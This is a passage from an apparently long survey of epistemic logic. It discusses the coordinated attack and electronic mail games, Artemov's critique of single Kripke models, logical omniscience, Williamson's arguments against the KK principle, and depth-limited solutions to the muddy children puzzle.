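Even common p-belief is not always enough. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals in peacetime, meeting every weekend somewhere along a main street with an open-air bar at one end and an indoor restaurant at the other. They would like to meet at the bar when it is dry and at the restaurant when it is wet, but above all they want to be in the same place. One of them can see the weather, while the other has a forecast that is almost always right. When the first sees that it is dry, he allows for the small chance that the forecast was wrong and stands slightly closer to the restaurant than the spot where his friend goes on a dry forecast. His friend makes a similar adjustment. Each adjustment shrinks the distance between the dry-day spot and the wet-day spot, and in equilibrium it is zero. They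 must therefore meet at the same place in all weather, however accurate the forecast. In the attack problem, a high enough p is sufficient because the generals can only attack or hold back, so they cannot make such small adjustments.

### Rational generals who might be facing a fanatic

Common p-belief explains why the generals should use a simpler message system, but not why two people who have exchanged seventeen messages should still refuse to act. Lederman thinks it obvious that they could reasonably go ahead. He asks us to imagine them returning to court and telling the queen that they weren't ready because they had exchanged only seventeen messages.

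He thinks three claims conflict: rational generals will attack only if they commonly believe that they will both attack, messages cannot give them this common belief, and it can be rational to attack after a few messages. In the last claim, he uses "rational" to mean only that the action makes sense, which is the meaning we need if we expect people to be mostly rational and want to predict what they will do.

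Lederman rejects the first claim. One could instead reject the second and say that the generals do have common belief after five or six messages. Lederman grants that some people may attack because they have not thought the matter through. But a general could notice exactly where the nested knowledge stops and still reason that the other has received three messages, that any sensible person would attack after three, and that he should therefore attack too, and nothing seems wrong with this reasoning.

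That claim rests on a theorem with two assumptions about each general:

- *Rationality:* a general who attacks believes that the other will attack.
- *Transparency:* a general who attacks believes that he or she is attacking.

The theorem is that if both assumptions are true of both generals, and the generals commonly believe that they are, then whenever both attack, they commonly believe that both attack. In this proof, a means "both attack" and E means "both believe". The assumptions imply that if a is true, so is E a. If both generals believe the assumptions, they can also infer E a from a, so E a implies E E a. Each further level of belief in the assumptions gives one further level of belief that both attack.

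The proof depends on every level of belief in its assumptions. If the generals have only n levels of belief in each other's rationality, they may have only n + 1 levels of belief that both attack. Lederman proves this with a model in which the generals, here called Ann and Bob, have no false beliefs, because the model's links are equivalence relations.

| World | Who attacks | Ann cannot rule out | Bob cannot rule out | Levels of belief that both attack | Levels of belief that both are rational |
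|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | 1 | 1, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | both | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | both | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | both | 4, 5 | 3, 4 | 0 | Ann is not rational |
| 5 | Ann only | 4, 5 | 5, 6 | "both attack" is false | Ann is not rational |
| 6 | neither | 6 | 5, 6 | "both attack" is false | 0 |

At world 4, Ann is not rational in Lederman's sense, because she attacks although she cannot rule out world 5, where Bob holds back. At world 3, both generals are rational, because each believes that the other is attacking. But Bob cannot rule out world 4, so he does not believe that Ann is rational. At world 1, both are rational, both believe that both are, and both believe that both believe it. They attack together, but they lack common belief that they will, because a chain of links still leads to world 5. Inserting more worlds between 3 and 4 can give them any finite number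 of levels of belief in each other's rationality.

Lederman illustrates the model with two generals who have never met. Each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who would attack without caring what happened to his soldiers, and that the other suspects the same of him. They exchange notes saying "I will attack only if I believe that you will." After one note each way, they have two levels of belief in each other's rationality but not a third, as at world 1. It can then be rational for them to attack, although it could not be if they had complete common belief in each other's rationality.

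Halpern and Moses proved their own theorem from a stronger assumption, that the protocol never allows one general to attack alone. Lederman regards this as reasonable for designing protocols but odd as a description of the generals' thinking. Under this assumption, it would be common belief that if either general attacked, the other would too, but the generals hesitate because they do not believe this.

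The same approach works for the electronic mail game, where it needs a small "seed" of irrationality. Lederman gives each player two possible types, which we can call bold and cautious.

| Type | What this type thinks about the other player | Attacks after sending |
|---|---|---|
| Bold Ann | certain that Bob is bold | one or more messages |
| Cautious Ann | 60% bold, 40% cautious | two or more |
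| Bold Bob | 60% bold, 40% cautious | one or more |
| Cautious Bob | certain that Ann is cautious | two or more |

Only bold Ann acts irrationally, by attacking after a single message when she should expect to lose about 0.51. Bold Bob thinks he is probably facing her, so after sending one message he expects to gain about 0.40 by attacking. Cautious Ann thinks she is probably facing bold Bob, so she can rationally attack after two messages, and cautious Bob can rely on her to do so. If both players are in fact cautious, they are rational, each is certain that the other is rational, and they attack after two messages each. The figures here assume that 1% of messages get lost, rather than Lederman's 10%, and the strategies still work.

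### Does this give up too much of game theory?

Lederman argues that common knowledge of rationality, which game theorists usually assume, was never part of what it means to be rational. This is his reply to a possible objection that he escapes the paradox by discarding the theory that produced it. The ordinary theory of individual decisions specifies what an agent should do given her beliefs, and it places very few requirements on the beliefs themselves. She may be rational without being certain of the laws of physics, and whether another person is rational is also a fact about the world that she could be wrong about. Lederman compares assuming common knowledge of rationality to treating planets as points in classical mechanics, which makes the calculations manageable and often gives the right answer but doesn't imply that planets have no size.

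Lederman argues that the paradox does not return if we stipulate that the generals have common belief in their rationality. He accepts that such generals could not attack, but he thinks our intuition that attacking would be reasonable is about ordinary people, who may have no such common belief.

This seems to answer the charge of irrationality. The theorem derives its conclusion from common belief in rationality, and neither general has to hold that belief to be rational. But the answer makes behavior harder to predict. With common certainty of rationality, the electronic mail game has exactly one solution. Without it, the number of messages after which the players attack depends on what each suspects about the other. Lederman's models show that attacking can be rational, but they don't predict when it will happen. It is also uncomfortable that the generals can cooperate only because each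 might be thought a fanatic. They would need more messages the better they came to know each other as careful reasoners.

Lederman leaves open that an assumption other than common belief in rationality is at fault. His theorem also assumes common belief that any general who believes two things believes their conjunction, and denying this would also block the proof. His *Common Knowledge* mentions a more moderate possibility, based on Monderer and Samet's work. For suitable values of p, players can have common p-belief in the rules of the electronic mail game and in each other's rationality, and still attack after finitely many messages. On that view, common knowledge is the wrong notion for explaining behaviour, but a notion with a similar structure may be the right one.

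*The E-Mail Game Revisited* (Dulleck 2002) changes the players' reasoning instead of their beliefs about rationality. They use "rough induction", which skips some of the inductive steps. The better outcome then becomes an equilibrium. The players' expected payoffs change gradually as messages become less reliable, whereas in Rubinstein's game the slightest unreliability prevents all cooperation.

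### What people do in experiments

Laboratory participants do not behave as Rubinstein's solution predicts. Lederman reviews experiments on close relatives of the two problems and reports that many people choose the equivalent of attacking after finitely many messages. When they first play a game like Rubinstein's, they take the riskier action fairly often after only a few messages. This could be a mistake caused by a complicated and unfamiliar task, but Lederman replies that people also coordinate by unreliable messages in daily life, and a theory that counts all of that as error is not much use for predicting what people do.

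How people learn something can affect whether they act on it. In one experiment, pairs of participants decided whether to attempt a risky joint action. More of them tried when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger had told both, or when each had learned the payoffs separately. The researchers concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category, which lets them coordinate.

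Lederman thinks these results show less than that. He distinguishes common knowledge from *public information*, which is information that is out in the open in the ordinary sense. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Greco, a professor offers each of her students $10 if they all write down the name of the same American state, other than the one they are in. They will probably all write "Maine" if she first tells the whole class that she grew up there, but probably not if she whispers it to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else. She could instead add that she is telling everyone, or that she has told everyone that she is telling everyone, and so on, with each addition giving the students one more level of knowledge.

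A loudspeaker differs from a messenger in the same way that the announcement differs from the whispers. It both adds levels of "everyone knows" and makes the situation open and familiar. Participants who respond only to the openness would behave the same way as participants who represent every level. Lederman therefore concludes that no experiment he knows of separates the two explanations. Such an experiment would have to add levels of knowledge while keeping the situation equally open, or make the situation more open without adding levels.

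The evidence about common knowledge of rationality is better. The most popular models of behaviour in these games assume that each person can reason only a limited number of steps about what a rational opponent would do, and they fit the data better than models with common knowledge of rationality. In the electronic mail game, the first step rules out attacking for a player who has sent no messages. The second rules it out for Ann if she has sent one message, and the third for Bob if he has sent one. A player who stops after three steps and has sent two messages has found no argument against attacking.

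## Does a story determine its model?

Game theorists usually add common knowledge of rationality to the generals' story, which does not mention it. Modellers make similar additions whenever they turn a few sentences into a Kripke model. Artemov (2022), in *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic*, objects that modellers usually pick one "natural" model and treat it as the definition of the story, even though many other models fit the same words.

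### One coin, several models

In Artemov's example, a coin lands heads up, and Ann sees it but Bob does not. Students normally draw two worlds, heads and tails, which Ann can tell apart and Bob cannot. At the heads world of this model, Ann knows that Bob does not know the coin is heads up, and Bob knows that Ann knows which side is up. Neither statement follows from the story, because Ann may suspect that Bob has peeked, and Bob may not know whether Ann has looked.

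Three of the earlier coin models fit this story, but they disagree about these two statements.

| Model | Marked world | Ann knows that Bob does not know it is heads | Bob knows that Ann knows which side is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two worlds: Bob watched Ann look | heads | true | true |
| Four worlds: Bob cannot tell whether Ann looked | heads, Ann looked | true | false |
| Eight worlds: neither can tell whether the other looked | heads, only Ann looked | false | false |

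The two-world model adds the most to the story, by making it common knowledge that Ann knows which side is up and that Bob does not.

### Descriptions that settle every statement

Artemov makes the objection precise by treating a description as a set of formulas. A formula follows from the description if we can derive it using the logic S5. An *exact model* of the description is a pointed Kripke model in which the formulas true at the marked world are exactly those that follow from the description. A description is *deductively complete* if, for every formula in the language, either the formula or its negation follows. Artemov proves that a consistent description has an exact model if and only if it is deductively complete.

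Every formula is either true or false at the marked world of a model. So, for one direction, if the true formulas are exactly those that follow from the description, then for every formula, either it or its negation follows.

For the other direction, suppose a description is consistent and complete. Then the set of all formulas that follow from it contains exactly one of p and "not p" for every formula p. The *canonical model* is a very large model whose worlds are all the consistent sets with this property. Agent i has a link from a set u to a set v if v contains every formula p for which u contains K_i p. By a standard result, a formula is true at a world of this model exactly when it belongs to the set that forms that world. The set of formulas that follow from our description is one of these worlds, and marking it gives an exact model.

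With one agent and one basic fact, the canonical model that this proof produces has four worlds, since the fact may be true or false and the agent may or may not know which. With two agents, it has as many worlds as there are real numbers, so nobody could draw it.

Suppose there are two agents, Ann and Bob, and a single fact m. The description "m" leaves open whether either of them knows m. "Everyone knows m" leaves open whether Ann knows that Bob knows it. But "m is common knowledge" determines the truth value of every formula, because m is then true at every reachable world, and any such model is bisimilar to a one-world model.

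We can complete the coin story similarly, by adding that it is common knowledge that Ann knows which side is up and Bob does not. The students' two-world model is an exact model of this longer story.

Artemov offers the intuition that most descriptions of what people know are incomplete. This is plausible because ordinary stories stop after one or two levels of "she knows that he knows", while the language has no limit on nesting.

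### Why the muddy children pass the test

In Artemov's description of the muddy children before their father speaks, it is common knowledge that each child knows whether each of the others is muddy and that no child knows whether she herself is. If we add which children are muddy, the description is complete, and the cube with the corresponding corner marked is an exact model. Artemov proves this from the axioms by induction on the structure of formulas, and mentions that a proof by bisimulation is also possible.

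For the bisimulation, take any model of the description and ignore the worlds that no chain of links reaches from the marked one. Pair each remaining world w with the corner of the cube where the same children are muddy. The basic facts then match, and so do the links:

- If Ann has a link from w to v, the other children's foreheads are the same at both worlds, because she knows at w what they look like. The two corners therefore differ at most in Ann's digit, and she has a link between them in the cube.
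- In the cube, Ann has a link from w's corner to itself and to the corner where only her own digit differs. She has a link from w to itself, which matches the first. She also does not know at w whether she is muddy, so she has a link to a world where her forehead is different and the others' are the same, which matches the second.

Every model of the description therefore satisfies the same formulas as the cube. So for each formula, either it or its negation is true in all of these models, and by the completeness of S5 we can derive the true one from the description.

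The coin story and the puzzle are more alike than this suggests. In Artemov's wording of the puzzle, the children see each other's foreheads but not their own, just as Ann sees the coin and Bob does not. He adds common knowledge to the children's story and calls this a straightforward formalisation, but he does not add it to the coin story. Readers accept the puzzle's formalisation because they expect common knowledge to be added there.

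His variant, Muddy Children Explicit, fails the test. The children again see each other's foreheads, but the father tells them exactly how many are muddy, and it becomes common knowledge that every child knows whether she is muddy. The story does not specify whether any of them knew beforehand. If there are two children and both are muddy, the initial description entails neither "Ann already knew that she was muddy" nor its negation, so it has no exact model.

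If the father says that exactly k children are muddy, a child who sees k muddy foreheads knows she is clean, and one who sees k − 1 knows she is muddy. All the children can follow this reasoning, so the outcome is the same whether or not one of them had looked in a mirror.

### Reasoning from all the models

Artemov therefore proposes to replace the single model with all the models of a description. A statement holds in the story if it is true at the marked world of every such model, which, by the completeness of S5, means we can derive it from the description. One counterexample is enough to show that a statement does not hold in the story. For example, the four-world coin model shows that we cannot conclude that Bob knows Ann has seen the coin.

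This method can also solve games in which the players know little about each other. In a short version of the centipede game, Alice makes the first and third moves and Bob makes the second. At each move, the player goes either down, which ends the game, or across, which lets it continue. Both players are rational and avoid risks, but the description includes nothing about what either knows of the other's rationality.

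At the last move, Alice would go down. Bob cannot rule this out, because nobody can know something false, so he would go down at his own move to be safe. Alice cannot rule that out either, so she goes down at once. The description has no exact model, because it leaves open whether Bob knows what Alice would do at the last move. But the players act the same way in all its models.

Single models can mislead, but they often give the right answer. Artemov suggests that this is because people who reason about a natural model avoid using features that the story does not support, just as a geometer draws one particular triangle but does not rely on its exact angles. A single finite model is also practical because a computer can check any formula in it by tracing links, whereas showing that something is true in every model requires a proof.

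### Do the agents know the model?

Artemov also objects that the usual way of reading a model assumes that the agents know the model. Ann can learn from Bob's silence only if she can work out what he would have known at other worlds. In Artemov's view, the usual solution of the muddy children puzzle is about robots programmed to reason about the cube.

*Knowing the Model* (Artemov, 2016) gives an example of an agent who does not know the whole model. Bob is tossing a coin, and Ann knows that it will land heads or tails. She has never considered Q, the fact that the stakes are too high for her to play without insurance. Q is true however the coin lands, so Ann knows Q in a Kripke model with only the worlds heads and tails. We can make her ignorant of Q by adding two worlds where it is false, but the model then describes an Ann who wonders about the stakes and would hurry to buy insurance.

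Artemov solves this by building the four-world model, recording which formulas are true at the two worlds where Q is true, and then removing the other two. Q is now true at every world that Ann considers possible, but she does not know that Q is true. The result is not a Kripke model, because the links no longer determine what she knows. Artemov concludes that Kripke models are, loosely speaking, the models that are common knowledge among the agents.

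The example does not quite describe someone who has never thought of Q. Artemov keeps all the axioms of S5, including negative introspection, so Ann knows that she does not know Q.

Aumann maintained that common knowledge of the agents' partitions is not an extra assumption. *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions* (Moscati 2007) examines his arguments. The earliest starts from the idea that a world is a complete description, including the information each agent receives. If Ann is unsure at some world which of two partitions Bob has, the description is incomplete, so we should split that world into two, one for each partition, which Ann cannot tell apart. The four-world coin model does this for Bob's uncertainty about Ann by dividing heads into HL and HN. Once we have made every such split, no uncertainty about partitions remains.

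Moscati objects that this may take an enormous number of splits. Even for two agents and one yes-or-no fact, the complete space needs as many worlds as there are real numbers. Size alone does not refute Aumann, but *How canonical is the canonical model?* (Heifetz 1999) raises a more serious difficulty. Even if the worlds are all the complete consistent sets of formulas, they do not determine the partitions. There are as many other partitions that fit the same formulas as there are sets of real numbers. Taking one particular choice of partitions to be common knowledge is therefore a further assumption.

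Because every formula is finite, we can sometimes divide an infinite cell of Ann's partition into two parts so that every formula true somewhere in the cell is true somewhere in both parts, much as every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers. Ann can then rule out more worlds, but she knows exactly the same formulas.

Aumann later argued that "knowing" Bob's partition means only understanding what it is for Bob to know something. Moscati replies that such knowledge is of little use in a game. Ann may be able to predict what Bob will do if she knows that he knows it will snow, but not if she only understands what it would mean for him to know it. But Aumann seems to have intended this weaker sense only for knowledge of partitions, not for nested knowledge of facts.

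Moscati reaches the same conclusion as Aumann in a different way. In his example, a variable v takes a value from 1 to 6, which gives six worlds. Ann's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}, and Bob's are {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. Suppose v is 1. Ann knows that v is at most 3, because her cell {1, 2} lies inside {1, 2, 3}. Bob knows that v is at most 4 at exactly the worlds 1, 2 and 3, so "v is at most 3" and "Bob knows that v is at most 4" are the same event. Ann therefore also knows that Bob knows that v is at most 4.

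Ann would seem to need to know Bob's partition to draw this conclusion, but Moscati argues that Aumann's formalism requires no further assumption about what she knows, because knowledge in it applies to sets of worlds, however we describe them. He admits that real knowledge is different, since someone can know that a triangle has equal sides without knowing that it has equal angles. So although the conclusion follows within the formalism, a modeller must still decide whether the people in a story know enough about each other for the formalism to describe them.

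### Stating all that an agent knows

Artemov's description of the muddy children has to include what the children do not know. One can instead state what each agent knows and add that she knows nothing else. Hector Levesque introduced an operator for this in 1990. The formula O_a p means that p is all Ann knows. Ann may also know an unrelated fact q if K_a p is true, but not if O_a p is true. For a single agent, O_a p means that the worlds she cannot rule out are exactly the worlds where p is true.

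With several agents, we also have to include everything the others might know. Belle and Lakemeyer (2015), in *Only Knowing Meets Common Knowledge*, do this level by level. The first level contains the ways the facts might be, the next adds what each agent might believe about the facts, and so on without end. This infinite sequence lets them combine only-knowing with common knowledge. For instance, if all Ann knows is a plain fact p, then p is not common knowledge, because she knows nothing about what Bob knows. It also cannot be common knowledge that p is all Ann knows, because she would then know something about Bob's knowledge.

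They use this logic to derive the solution to the muddy children puzzle. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only children and both are muddy. After their father speaks, all that Ann knows is that Bob is muddy, that he knows whether she is, and that it is common knowledge that at least one of them is muddy. All that Bob knows is the same with the names exchanged. It follows, without a separate assumption, that neither knows that he or she is muddy. After both children say that they don't know, Ann works out that she is muddy by the usual argument for two children. Of what she knew from the start, the argument uses only that Bob knows at least one of them is muddy and that he knows whether she is.

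Belle and Lakemeyer state the result for any number of children but give the argument only for two. With three, their starting description seems too weak. Ann knows that Bob and Carol can see her, but not that they can see each other. If they can't, they might never learn that they are muddy, even if Ann is clean. Ann therefore cannot learn from their repeated answers that she is muddy. We could close the gap by adding common knowledge that all the children see each other. As with the coin, a story that seems complete may leave out a level of knowledge that the solution needs.

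### Fewer worlds for the same puzzle

The choice of worlds also affects the size of a model. For n muddy children, the cube has 2^n worlds, but Artemov points out that the length of his description grows only with the square of n. In poker, four players can be dealt hands from a 52-card pack in more than 10^24 ways. Short rules describe all these worlds, though no player could list them.

Gierasimczuk and Szymanik's *A Note on a Generalization of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2011) gives a much smaller model by counting the muddy children instead of recording which ones are muddy. The pair (c, m) stands for c clean children and m muddy ones. With n children, there are n + 1 possible totals. Each child sees n − 1 others, so there are n possible observations, which makes 2n + 1 states. These states form two neighbouring rows of a triangle of number pairs that linguists use to study words such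 as "most" and "at least".

| Children | Worlds in the cube | States in the number triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 21 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 41 |

Suppose again that Ann and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean, so the actual total is (1,2). Ann and Bob each see one clean child and one muddy one, so each observes (1,1). Each can extend this to (2,1), if clean, or to (1,2), if muddy. Carol sees (0,2), which she can extend to (1,2) or (0,3).

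The father's statement deletes the total (3,0). A child who saw (2,0) would now be left with only (2,1) and would know that she was muddy. Nobody speaks up, so (2,1) is deleted too. Ann and Bob, who each see (1,1), are then left with only (1,2), so they know that they are muddy. When they say so, Carol learns that she is clean.

This works because all the muddy children see the same numbers and so reach their conclusion together, as do all the clean children. If we leave out the observations, the totals form a chain like the one in Consecutive Numbers. With m muddy children, each muddy child cannot rule out m − 1, and each clean child cannot rule out m + 1.

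The smaller model drops all information about which children are muddy. At (1,2), we cannot ask whether Ann is muddy or whether Bob knows that she is. We also cannot use the model for announcements about particular children, such as "Bob or Carol is muddy". Gierasimczuk and Szymanik do not give a full language for the model, and say it preserves only what matters for whether and when the children find out.

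It does give a simple test for any announcement about the number of muddy children. If the announcement is true, all the children eventually find out whether they are muddy if and only if the announcement rules out at least one total. The number of steps until some child can tell is the distance from the actual number of muddy children to the nearest number ruled out. "At least one" rules out 0, so if k children are muddy, some child can tell after k steps. "An even number" rules out the numbers just above and below the actual one, so everyone knows at once. With two children, "at most two" rules out nothing, so it never helps.

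### Types, and why no space contains everything

So far in this section, agents either can or cannot rule out a world. If we also give each agent a probability for every event, we get the models that John Harsanyi developed for games in 1967–68. Aumann's *Interactive epistemology II* (1999) similarly adds probabilities to his worlds and partitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge also counts Harsanyi among those who argued that people need something like common knowledge to draw certain conclusions about each other.

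In Harsanyi's models, each player has a *type*, which determines the probabilities she gives to the facts and to the other players' types. In the electronic mail game, for example, a player can be bold or cautious. Bold Bob thinks there is a 60% chance that he is facing bold Ann, who is certain that he is bold. He therefore thinks it at least 60% likely that Ann is certain he is bold. We can continue in this way to work out what each type believes about the others' beliefs at every level.

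A list of types leaves out possibilities just as a small Kripke model does. We could avoid choosing if one space contained every possible state of the players' beliefs. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that such a universal space exists for probabilistic beliefs under suitable mathematical conditions. But Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet proved in 1998 that no single knowledge space contains a counterpart of every state in every other space, even for two agents and one yes-or-no fact.

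This is consistent with the existence of the canonical model, which has a world for every complete consistent set of formulas, because finite formulas do not capture everything that agents can know. Suppose that, for every k, Ann cannot rule out that Bob and Carol have k levels of "everyone knows" about some fact. She may or may not be able to rule out that they have all the levels at once, which would be common knowledge. Exactly the same formulas built only from the individual K's can be true in both cases. We could add an operator for common knowledge, but similar questions would arise about infinite combinations of the new formulas, and Heifetz and Samet showed that this process never ends.

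Probabilities avoid the difficulty because they are continuous. If Bob and Carol have the first k + 1 levels, they also have the first k, so the probability Ann gives to their having all the levels is the limit of the probabilities she gives to their having the first k. Her probabilities for the finite levels therefore determine her probability for common knowledge. Moscati also attributes the contrast to this continuity, which the knowledge operator lacks.

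The theorem still allows a modeller to find a large enough model for a particular story. But it means that Aumann's method of splitting worlds cannot produce one final space that covers every story, so the modeller always has to decide which possibilities to include.

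## What do the models assume about how well agents reason?

Once a modeller has chosen the worlds and links, the truth clause for K_i determines everything that each agent knows. Under this clause, a model cannot represent an agent who has the information she needs but fails to see what follows from it.

Suppose Ann knows p and also knows that p implies q. Both statements are true at every world she cannot rule out, so q is true at all those worlds, and she knows q. She also knows any statement that is true at every world of the model, which includes every truth of logic, however long its proof. Knowing every logical consequence of what one knows is called *logical omniscience*. It holds whichever worlds are linked, so we cannot avoid it by changing the links.

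Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, notes that in these models, if two statements are true at the same worlds, an agent who knows one also knows the other. Mathematical truths hold at every world, so an agent who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 also knows Fermat's Last Theorem.

The muddy children puzzle shows how much this assumes. Suppose there are ten children, all muddy. Before their father speaks, E^9 of "somebody is muddy" is true, so Ann knows that Bob knows that Carol knows, and so on through nine names, that somebody is muddy. The same holds for every sequence of nine names that starts with Ann's, and there are a hundred million of these if names can repeat. In the model, Ann knows after nine silences that she is muddy, without working anything out. A real child could see and hear everything Ann does and still not know the answer.

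### Testing the links

The rest of S5 depends on the properties of the links, which we can question one at a time. Reflexivity is the hardest of these to give up when modeling knowledge, because nobody can know something false.

Symmetry is a less secure assumption. Suppose Ann is either awake or having a vivid dream. While dreaming, she cannot rule out that she is awake, but perhaps when awake she can rule out that she is dreaming. The link then runs only from the dream to waking life. In the dream she does not know that she is awake, since she isn't. But she cannot rule out the waking world, where she does know it, so she does not know that she lacks this knowledge. Negative introspection fails, although the truth axiom and positive introspection still hold. Williamson says in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* that we need one-way links of this kind to describe a deceived person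 without making everyone else equally uncertain.

Transitivity gives positive introspection, which philosophers call the KK principle: if you know something, you know that you know it. Williamson's objection starts from imprecise perception. In a long line of people arranged from tallest to shortest, you may see no difference in height between neighbours but easily see that the first person is taller than the last.

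To turn this into a model, he imagines a clock face with one hand and no marks. Suppose the hand has sixty possible positions, one for each minute, and Ann cannot distinguish positions that are two minutes apart or less. Each position is a world. Let p be "the hand is within two minutes of the top".

| Position of the hand | Positions Ann cannot rule out | Does she know p? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (top) | 58, 59, 0, 1, 2 | yes |
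| 1 | 59, 0, 1, 2, 3 | no |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | no |

When the hand is at 0, Ann knows p. But she cannot rule out position 1, where she would not know p, so she does not know that she knows it. The links are not transitive, because they lead from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4 but not from 0 to 4. So they do not form a partition, and Aumann's formalism cannot represent what Ann sees.

The same construction works whenever links are not transitive. Suppose links lead from w to v and from v to u, but not from w to u. Let p be true at exactly the worlds the agent cannot rule out at w. She knows p at w but not at v, so at w she does not know that she knows p.

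The failure can be severe. At 0, five positions are possible for all Ann knows, and she knows p at only one of them. If the five are equally likely, the probability on her evidence that she knows p is 1 in 5. If she could not tell apart positions up to ten minutes apart, the probability would be 1 in 21. Williamson concludes that people can know something even when their evidence makes it almost certain that they do not know it.

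### The margin-for-error argument

Williamson's best-known argument against KK rests mainly on the premise that knowledge needs a margin for error, not on a particular set of links. If the hand is at position n, Ann does not know that it is not at n + 1, because she could not see the difference. So if she does know that the hand is not at n + 1, it is not at n. Suppose she has thought about her eyesight and knows this rule.

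The hand is at 0, and Ann can see that it is not at 30. By KK, she knows that she knows this, so she can use the rule to work out that it is not at 29. By KK again, she knows that she knows it is not at 29, so she can work out that it is not at 28. After thirty steps, she would know that the hand is not at 0, but it is at 0. Williamson keeps the rule and rejects KK.

Critics have mostly attacked the rule. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) argues that the key premise is ambiguous and does not support the conclusion when properly stated. Mahtani, in *Williamson on inexact knowledge* (2008), objects that the argument for margins fails when the quantity could not easily have been different. If the hand is stuck at 0, for example, Ann's belief that it is not at 1 could not easily have been false.

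Cohen (2023), in *The uncoordinated teachers puzzle*, offers an analogy. Aya tells her students that there will be no quiz on Monday. Her colleague Bob adds that there will be a quiz this week, and that if they know from what Aya told them that a given day has no quiz, the next day has none either. One student rules out Tuesday, then Wednesday and every later day, and concludes that the teachers have contradicted each other. But the students rely partly on what Bob said to rule out Tuesday, so his rule does not let them rule out Wednesday. Similarly, the margin rule may hold only for what Ann knows by looking. She knows partly by inference that the hand is not at 29, so the argument would stop after one step.

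This reply blocks the thirty-step argument but does not show that the clock model is wrong. Defenders of KK can build more complicated models of the clock in which the principle holds. Williamson responds by proving that KK still fails in a wide range of more detailed models, provided they treat all positions of the hand alike and meet a few other conditions. *Knowledge from Probability* (2021) leaves the choice open by defining the links in two ways, one of which makes them transitive.

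### Available information and actual thought

The usual defence of logical omniscience is that K_i p means only that p follows from agent i's information, whether or not she has thought of it. This reading is enough to prove that something is impossible. For example, if perfect reasoners cannot coordinate an attack by messenger, less able generals with the same messages cannot be sure of doing so either.

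The standard solution to the muddy children puzzle assumes that the children can work out what follows from their information. Fagin and colleagues point out that a child must do this to answer "yes", so her having the information is not enough to predict that she will speak up.

The defence does not save KK either. When the hand is at 0, Ann is not even in a position to know that she knows p, because no amount of thought would improve her view of the clock. Williamson is therefore willing to assume logical omniscience in his own models, and remarks that "bad logic cannot compensate for bad eyesight". He reports that Robert Stalnaker goes further and defends omniscience as literally true.

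### Awareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced awareness logic in the 1980s to separate the information an agent has from the thoughts she can use. At each world, each agent has an *awareness set* of the formulas she is aware of there. *Logic of Awareness for Nested Knowledge* (2024) calls K_i p *implicit* knowledge. An agent has *explicit* knowledge of p if K_i p is true and p is in her awareness set.

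Awareness sets suit Artemov's coin game, in which Ann knows Q (that the stakes are too high to play without insurance) only implicitly, because she has never considered it. If we leave every formula containing Q out of her awareness set, she does not explicitly know Q, and she does not explicitly know that she doesn't know it, because that statement also contains Q. Artemov's own model could not give the second result.

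Awareness sets can also stop an agent from drawing conclusions. If Ann's set contains p and "if p then q" but not q, she can explicitly know the first two without explicitly knowing q.

A weakness of awareness sets is that they limit which conclusions an agent can reach but not how she reaches them. In the muddy children puzzle, suppose Ann and Bob are muddy, and Ann is aware of every plain fact about mud but of no statement about what Bob knows. Bob's silence at the first question still deletes the world where she is clean. Since she is aware of the statement "Ann is muddy", she now knows it explicitly, although she could not have followed the only argument for it, which depends on what Bob knows.

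We could instead count Ann as aware of a statement only once she has worked it out, and leave "Ann is muddy" out of her set. But then we have decided in advance that she will not answer. A modeller can fit almost any pattern of missed conclusions by choosing suitable sets, so the logic predicts little without a separate theory of what the sets contain.

### A solution without common knowledge

Another approach limits how deeply agents can nest thoughts about each other. Mamoru Kaneko and Nobu-Yuki Suzuki developed a logic of *shallow depths*, in which the modeller lists the chains of agents that reasoning may follow. If Ann–Bob–Carol is the longest chain on the list, Ann can reason about how Bob reasons about Carol's reasoning, but no deeper.

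Kline (2012), in *Evaluations of Epistemic Components for Resolving the Muddy Children Puzzle*, uses this logic to find out exactly what one child needs when all three are muddy. In his version, a child who believes she is muddy raises her hand. Ann can solve the puzzle if she starts with six beliefs:

- Bob believes that Carol believes that somebody is muddy.
- If Ann is clean, Bob believes that she is clean.
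- Bob believes that if Ann is clean, Carol believes that Ann is clean.
- Bob believes that if Bob is clean, Carol believes that Bob is clean.
- If Bob believes that he is muddy, he raises his hand.
- Bob believes that if Carol believes that she is muddy, she raises her hand.

At the first question, Ann cannot conclude anything about her own face. Nobody raises a hand, so before the second question she adds the belief that Bob believes Carol did not raise hers. Ann thinks Bob reasons that Carol would have raised her hand if she had seen two clean faces, and concludes that he or Ann is muddy. Ann still cannot tell which of them is.

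Nobody raises a hand at the second question either, and Ann now adds the belief that Bob did not raise his. If she were clean, Bob would have believed that he was the muddy one and raised his hand. She concludes that she is muddy and raises her hand at the third question.

This solution uses no common knowledge. It needs even less than E^3 of "somebody is muddy", because E^3 covers all twenty-seven sequences of three names and Ann needs only Ann–Bob–Carol. She doesn't use the mud she sees on Bob and Carol, the truth axiom or either introspection axiom, so the dispute about KK does not affect the puzzle.

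Kline proves that no solution takes fewer than three stages. He also proves that every three-stage solution contains all six beliefs, the same two observations in the same order, and a chain of three agents. These results depend on which beliefs he allows as candidates and on his rule that a child adds only one observation at each stage. If Ann could add both observations after the first question, she could derive that she was muddy one stage earlier. Kline excludes this because Bob would not yet have had time to respond to Carol's inaction, but Kline imposes that timing from outside the logic.

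He also extends the solution to n muddy children, with n stages and beliefs nested n deep. However, the agents are still perfect logicians within each permitted chain.

### Giving each child a depth

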